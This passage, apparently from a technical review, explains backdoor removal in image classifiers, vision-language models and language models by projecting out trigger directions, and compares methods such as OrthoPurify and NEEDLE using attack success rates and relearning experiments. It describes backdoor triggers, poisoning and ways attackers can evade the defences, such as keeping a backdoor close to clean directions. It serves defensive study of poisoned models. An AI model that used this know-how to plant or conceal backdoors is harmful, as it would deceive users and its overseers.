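A negative result applies only to the property, layer and token position that the defender tested. Finding no sign of French doesn't rule out a trigger for French, and an intact refusal direction doesn't rule out a trigger that bypasses refusal. As a useful control, the defender could plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model and run the same probe. If the probe misses the known backdoor, its failure to find an unknown one is very weak evidence that none exists. Detecting the known backdoor would be only modest reassurance, because Mahmoud and colleagues' results varied so much between backdoors,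 even within one model.

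## What projection damages and what it leaves behind

Projection also weakens every feature that overlaps with the removed direction, so it preserves the network's ordinary behaviour only if the backdoor is separate from that behaviour. Researchers have found evidence of both separation and overlap, partly because they measured different things.

### Evidence that backdoors are separate

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues argued in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024) that networks learn a backdoor and their ordinary task almost independently. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. After ten passes through the data, the classifier's attack success rate (ASR) was already 100%, while its accuracy was only 71%. In another run, they trained on poisoned data for ten passes and then on clean data alone for 100. Accuracy rose to 91%, and the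 ASR stayed at 100%.

To explain this, they treat training as two tasks in sequence. Let θ_b be the network's weights once it has learned the backdoor, and θ_c its weights once it has also learned the ordinary task. If the weights change only slightly, the output on a triggered input x is approximately

f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If this gradient is perpendicular to the change in the weights, the last term is zero and ordinary training leaves the backdoor intact. Zhang and colleagues call this property orthogonality. A second property, linearity, means that a single hyperplane separates the backdoor behaviour from the clean behaviour. They compared 14 attacks with 12 defences and found the defences weakest against attacks that were low in either property.

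They measured an angle of 72° for BadNets after ten passes and 79° at the end. They count about 70° as orthogonal, which is generous, because two random directions in a network of this type, with about 11 million weights, would almost always be within a tenth of a degree of 90°.

Two weight changes can also be perpendicular even when their effects on activations are not. Suppose that ordinary training adds the matrix u x₁ᵀ to a layer's weights and the backdoor adds u x₂ᵀ, where x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular. The two weight changes are perpendicular because their dot product is (u·u)(x₁·x₂) = 0. But both change the layer's output only along u, so projecting u out of the output removes both effects.

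### Directions that the attack needs but can't use alone

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence of separation in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They studied models that answer questions about images or write captions. These models have an image encoder, a language model and a small network connecting the two. The researchers fine-tuned the connecting network so that a trigger in the image makes the model write "you have been hacked lol".

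Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to one weight matrix. They took the top k right singular vectors of ΔW from the backdoored model (the columns of V_b) and from a model fine-tuned on clean data (the columns of V_c). The singular values of V_bᵀV_c are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces that the two sets of vectors span. With k = 5, most of the angles were below 30°, but one was above 70° in each of the six attacks. The singular values of ΔW were almost the same with and without the backdoor, so the attack had redirected part of the update instead of making it larger, which they call direction hijacking.

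A defender usually has no clean fine-tuned model for comparison. Their method, OrthoPurify, makes a rough one by training the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. It then collects the directions more than 50° from this reference as the columns of a matrix D, and makes the edit

W_new = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

OrthoPurify stops the weight changes made by fine-tuning from responding to inputs along D, and leaves the original weights as they were. The projections described so far instead stop a layer from writing along a direction. OrthoPurify reduced the ASR from 82–100% to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Ordinary performance usually changed little, although one question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4.

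A control experiment on one BadNet model shows that the choice of directions matters. OrthoPurify removed three of the top ten directions. These three held 3.4% of the update's squared length, and removing them cut the ASR from 99.4% to 0%. Removing three of the ten at random left an average ASR of 70.7%. Removing the three most similar to the clean reference took away 15.4% of the squared length but only lowered the ASR to 83.8%, and it made the captions worse.

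The hijacked directions are necessary for the attack but not sufficient. When Yang and colleagues kept only these directions and discarded the rest of the update, the ASR was low. This could happen if the attack requires a signal above 5, and the hijacked and ordinary directions each contribute 4. Removing either set would then stop the attack. In two of the six attacks, removing the directions most similar to the reference also reduced the ASR to 0%, but damaged the captions more.

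A direction missing from the clean reference isn't necessarily part of a backdoor, either. OrthoPurify changed one clean model's caption score from 125.2 to 133.1, so it must have removed something even though the model had no backdoor.

Attackers can also bring the two sets of directions closer together. Yang and colleagues trained BadNet models with a penalty on any part of the update outside the reference subspace. When they lowered the defender's threshold to 20° to counter this, the edit still reduced the ASR to 0%. But a direction 20° from the reference subspace has 88% of its squared length inside it, so such a backdoor is only weakly separated from that subspace.

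### Overlap with refusal

The evidence of overlap is clearer in language models. NEEDLE, a method by Kim and colleagues, removes a backdoor direction while trying to preserve the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests.

For each layer, NEEDLE starts with the average trigger difference δ and the average ordinary activation μ. It subtracts the part of δ that lies along μ,

b̃ = δ − (μ·δ / ‖μ‖²) μ

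and scales the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction b. In the two-neuron example, δ is (3, 4) and the ordinary activation is (3, 1), so b̃ is (−0.9, 2.7). Projecting out this direction leaves the ordinary activation at (3, 1), whereas projecting out δ moved it to (1.44, −1.08). The triggered activation becomes (6.9, 2.3), which points the same way as the ordinary one but is 2.3 times as long. Most language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so this difference in length would largely disappear.

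To find the four refusal directions, Kim and colleagues paired 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 answers to other harmful requests and subtracted the activations within each pair. The average difference gives the first direction. The other three are the directions along which the differences vary most around that average. Together, the four directions span a rank-4 refusal subspace.

These directions affect refusal. In a backdoored Gemma model, removing the first one at a single layer lowered the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts from 95.3% to 48.4%, and removing all four lowered it to 18.0%. Removing equally large components along random directions instead of the four lowered it to between 56% and 81%.

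The table shows the fraction of each backdoor direction's squared length that lies inside the refusal subspace. Each figure is the square of the average cosine similarity that Kim and colleagues measured across the edited layers.

| Backdoor behaviour | Gemma, first refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, first refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "You are stupid!" | 1% | 16% | 8% | 35% |
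| Inserts a secret key into code | 1% | 4% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | 26% | 38% | 44% | 74% |

In a stream with 2,560 dimensions, a random direction would have about 0.2% of its squared length inside four of them. A defender who checked only the first refusal direction would miss most of the insult backdoor's overlap. Some of this overlap may come from the kind of text being compared, since insults and refusals are both short replies that don't help the user. The code backdoor, which adds one line to an otherwise ordinary answer, overlaps the least.

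### Removing the backdoor while preserving refusal

Let the columns of R be the four refusal directions, which are perpendicular and have length 1. NEEDLE takes the part of b outside the refusal subspace, u = (I − RRᵀ)b, and replaces each output matrix W with

W_new = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Because bᵀu = ‖u‖², the new matrix satisfies bᵀW_new = 0, so the layer no longer writes along b. It still writes along the refusal directions exactly as before, since Rᵀu = 0 gives RᵀW_new = RᵀW.

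For example, suppose that refusal is the first axis of a two-dimensional layer, that b is (0.6, 0.8), and that the trigger makes the layer output (3, 4). Ordinary projection would reduce this to (0, 0). NEEDLE's edit turns it into (3, −2.25), which has no component along b but still adds 3 along refusal. In general, if a share s of b's squared length lies in the refusal subspace, the edit leaves s/(1 − s) of the squared length of a shift along b. That is 19% when s = 0.16, and when s = 0.74 the remaining shift is longer than the original. The attack stops only if later layers depended on the component along b and can't use what remains.

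NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so after each one NEEDLE fits a small linear correction to the MLP output matrix to bring the refusal components back to their values before editing.

Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors on each model, combining the three behaviours with two triggers. Projection reduced the mean ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples with the trigger inserted, which also requires knowing the trigger, left mean ASRs of 29.4% on Gemma and 29.6% on Qwen.

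The effect on safety was less consistent. After NEEDLE, the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the Gemma models and fell by 3.7 on the Qwen models. The fall on Qwen came from one model, whose share dropped from 57.0% to 28.5%. The average for the other five Qwen models rose by 1.2 points.

An ablation study on one of Gemma's insult backdoors shows the effect of preserving refusal. Before any edit, the backdoored model had an attack success rate of 100% and responded harmfully to 47.5% of the harmful prompts.

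| Edit | ASR | Change in harmful responses, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5% | +14.0 |
| Preserve one refusal direction | 2.0% | +11.6 |
| Preserve four refusal directions, without the correction | 2.0% | +6.7 |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | +5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from preserving four directions instead of one. The correction accounts for less than a point, or about seven of the 749 test prompts, which could easily be chance. On the equivalent Qwen backdoor, removing the direction alone raised harmful responses by 12.8 points, while NEEDLE raised them by 4.0.

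Some of the 14-point increase may come from general damage, since removing random directions also made the models refuse less often. But preserving the refusal subspace more than halved the increase, which is good evidence that overlap caused much of it. Editing all 34 layers reduced the increase to 2.1 points and the ASR to 0%, but lowered general ability by 4.1% instead of 0.2%.

The hardest attack to remove was targeted refusal, in which the trigger makes the model refuse ordinary requests. Its ASR after NEEDLE was 0.0% and 6.5% for the two triggers on Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen. No other backdoor kept an ASR above 3%. This attack works by pushing the model towards refusal, and an edit that preserves everything a layer writes along the refusal directions also preserves that push.

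Kim and colleagues therefore change two steps for this backdoor. They estimate b from the same response with and without the trigger, as described earlier. They also include triggered prompts when fitting the correction, using the refusal components from the untriggered versions as targets. This helps cancel the trigger's push while preserving refusals of harmful requests.

### Overlap in a small adapter

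The overlap can be much larger inside a LoRA adapter. Fu and Gao measured it for each weight update in the poisoned Qwen adapter they used to compare pruning with projection. Their overlap index is the squared cosine similarity between the trigger direction and the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts. The index had a mean of 0.55 and a median of 0.61. In a second adapter, the mean was 0.47.

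Part of the reason is the number of dimensions. Two random directions in an n-dimensional space have an average squared cosine similarity of 1/n. In the full output space of 896 dimensions, the average is about 0.001. But a rank-8 adapter can write along only eight dimensions, so the trigger and clean directions must lie in the same eight-dimensional space, where the average is 0.125.

The measured overlap is still more than four times this. As with the polite phrases, B pulls both clean and triggered outputs towards the direction it stretches most, so a high overlap index doesn't show that this trigger is specially connected to the adapter's ordinary task.

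On this adapter, Fu and Gao also tried a version of NEEDLE that removes only the part of the trigger direction perpendicular to the clean direction. This leaves a share of the trigger direction's squared length equal to the overlap index S, or 55% on average. The ASR on their 240 queries fell only from 60.4% to 27.5%.

This is a poor test of NEEDLE, because NEEDLE's edit removes the whole component along the backdoor direction and Fu and Gao's version does not. Their version also protects one direction of ordinary output instead of a refusal subspace. But the conflict would affect other methods too, because any edit that leaves the adapter's output along the clean direction unchanged must leave at least a share S of a shift along the trigger direction.

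Without such protection, projection can erase useful training. Fu and Gao trained a clean adapter to give short replies, averaging 56 characters compared with 141 for the base model. When they projected out one direction, estimated from polite phrases, from each update, the average reply grew to 119 characters, about three-quarters of the way back to the base model. A general benchmark might not reveal this kind of loss. On 300 multiple-choice questions, the poisoned adapter scored 38.3% after projection, close to the base model's 38.7%.

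### Relearning a removed backdoor

An edit can also leave part of the backdoor behind without any visible effect. To check for this, Fu and Gao measured how quickly edited models relearned the attack. They merged each edited adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter, and trained it on five poisoned examples. They did the same with a base model that had never had the backdoor.

They tested several versions of projection. One-sided projection changes only B, while two-sided projection also changes A. They tried two two-sided edits, their own and one published by Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim. An epoch is one pass through the five examples. A lower loss means the model already assigns the attacker's answers a higher probability.

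| Starting model | ASR after one epoch | ASR after two epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Poisoned adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Pruned until the ASR was 0% | 91.7–100% | 100% | – |
| One-sided projection, one direction | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Li and Kim's two-sided projection | 91.7–97.2% | 100% | 0.48–0.69 |
| Fu and Gao's two-sided projection, one direction | 48.7% | 100% | 1.72 |
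| Two-sided projection, six directions | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |

Pruning and one-sided projection stopped the attack, but one epoch of retraining restored it almost completely. After the same training, the clean base model still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. The clean adapter learned the attack more slowly than the base model, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference.

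Fu and Gao give two explanations, depending on how training continues. If someone trains the edited adapter directly, A still responds to the trigger. Let u be the direction removed from B, a = Az the signal that A sends to B, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's output. The gradient for B along u is proportional to the average of

(u·g) aᵀ

This is usually not zero, because a still depends on the trigger and producing the attacker's text still requires output along u. When it isn't zero, one training step is enough to make B write along u again. On average, 3.5% of the gradient's squared length lay along u, about 31 times as much as for a random direction. But training almost any adapter to produce the attacker's text would create some gradient along u, so this result is weak evidence that A still contains a trigger detector.

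That explanation doesn't cover the experiment in the table, because merging the adapter removes A and B as separate matrices. Keeping the poisoned A but setting B to zero gave the same result as the clean base model. After projection, the merged weights still contain the rest of the update, (I − uuᵀ)BA, which carries 58% of the length of the trigger differences. Through this residual pathway, later layers still receive a signal that depends on the trigger, so the new adapter doesn't have to learn to detect it from nothing.

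In the 64-neuron example, pruning 37 neurons left an average triggered reading of 3.4, below the threshold of 5. The network stopped carrying out the attack, but it could still distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. If later training lowers the threshold to 2, the attack works on 98% of triggered inputs and occurs on only 0.1% of clean ones.

When Fu and Gao removed six directions on each side instead of one, the remaining trigger difference fell to 12% of its original length, and the ASR after one epoch fell from 100% to 0%. Larger edits also shrink the adapter, but its size doesn't explain the result, because randomly rotating the poisoned adapter's outputs also gave an ASR of 0% after one epoch without changing the length of the update.

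The clean base model reached an ASR of 100% after two epochs, so an attacker who can retrain the model gains little from what remains of the backdoor. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the edit left behind than of practical risk. It is unclear whether the edited models retained the trigger, the attacker's text, or both. Training on a new trigger with the old text, and then on the old trigger with new text, would distinguish these possibilities.

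Removing six directions didn't always eliminate the head start. In an adapter for another model, InternLM2.5-1.8B, the ASR still returned to 100% after one epoch. Kim and colleagues left the study of relearning after NEEDLE for future work.

Yang and colleagues found that the backdoor was harder to relearn after OrthoPurify than after pruning. They retrained edited models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Fifty were enough to restore a high ASR after pruning, while the ASR after OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. They conclude that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. But they compared OrthoPurify only with other defences and with no defence, not with a model that had never had the backdoor, so the experiment can't show that nothing was left.

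An ASR of 0% after pruning or projection shows that the edit removed something the attack needed, but not that the backdoor was confined to the removed neurons or directions. To check whether any of the backdoor remains, a defender can measure the trigger differences again after the edit. The defender can also retrain the edited model and a clean model on the backdoor, testing every few steps to compare how quickly they learn it. In Fu and Gao's experiment, a defender who waited until the second epoch to test would have found no difference between the clean base model and the edited ones.
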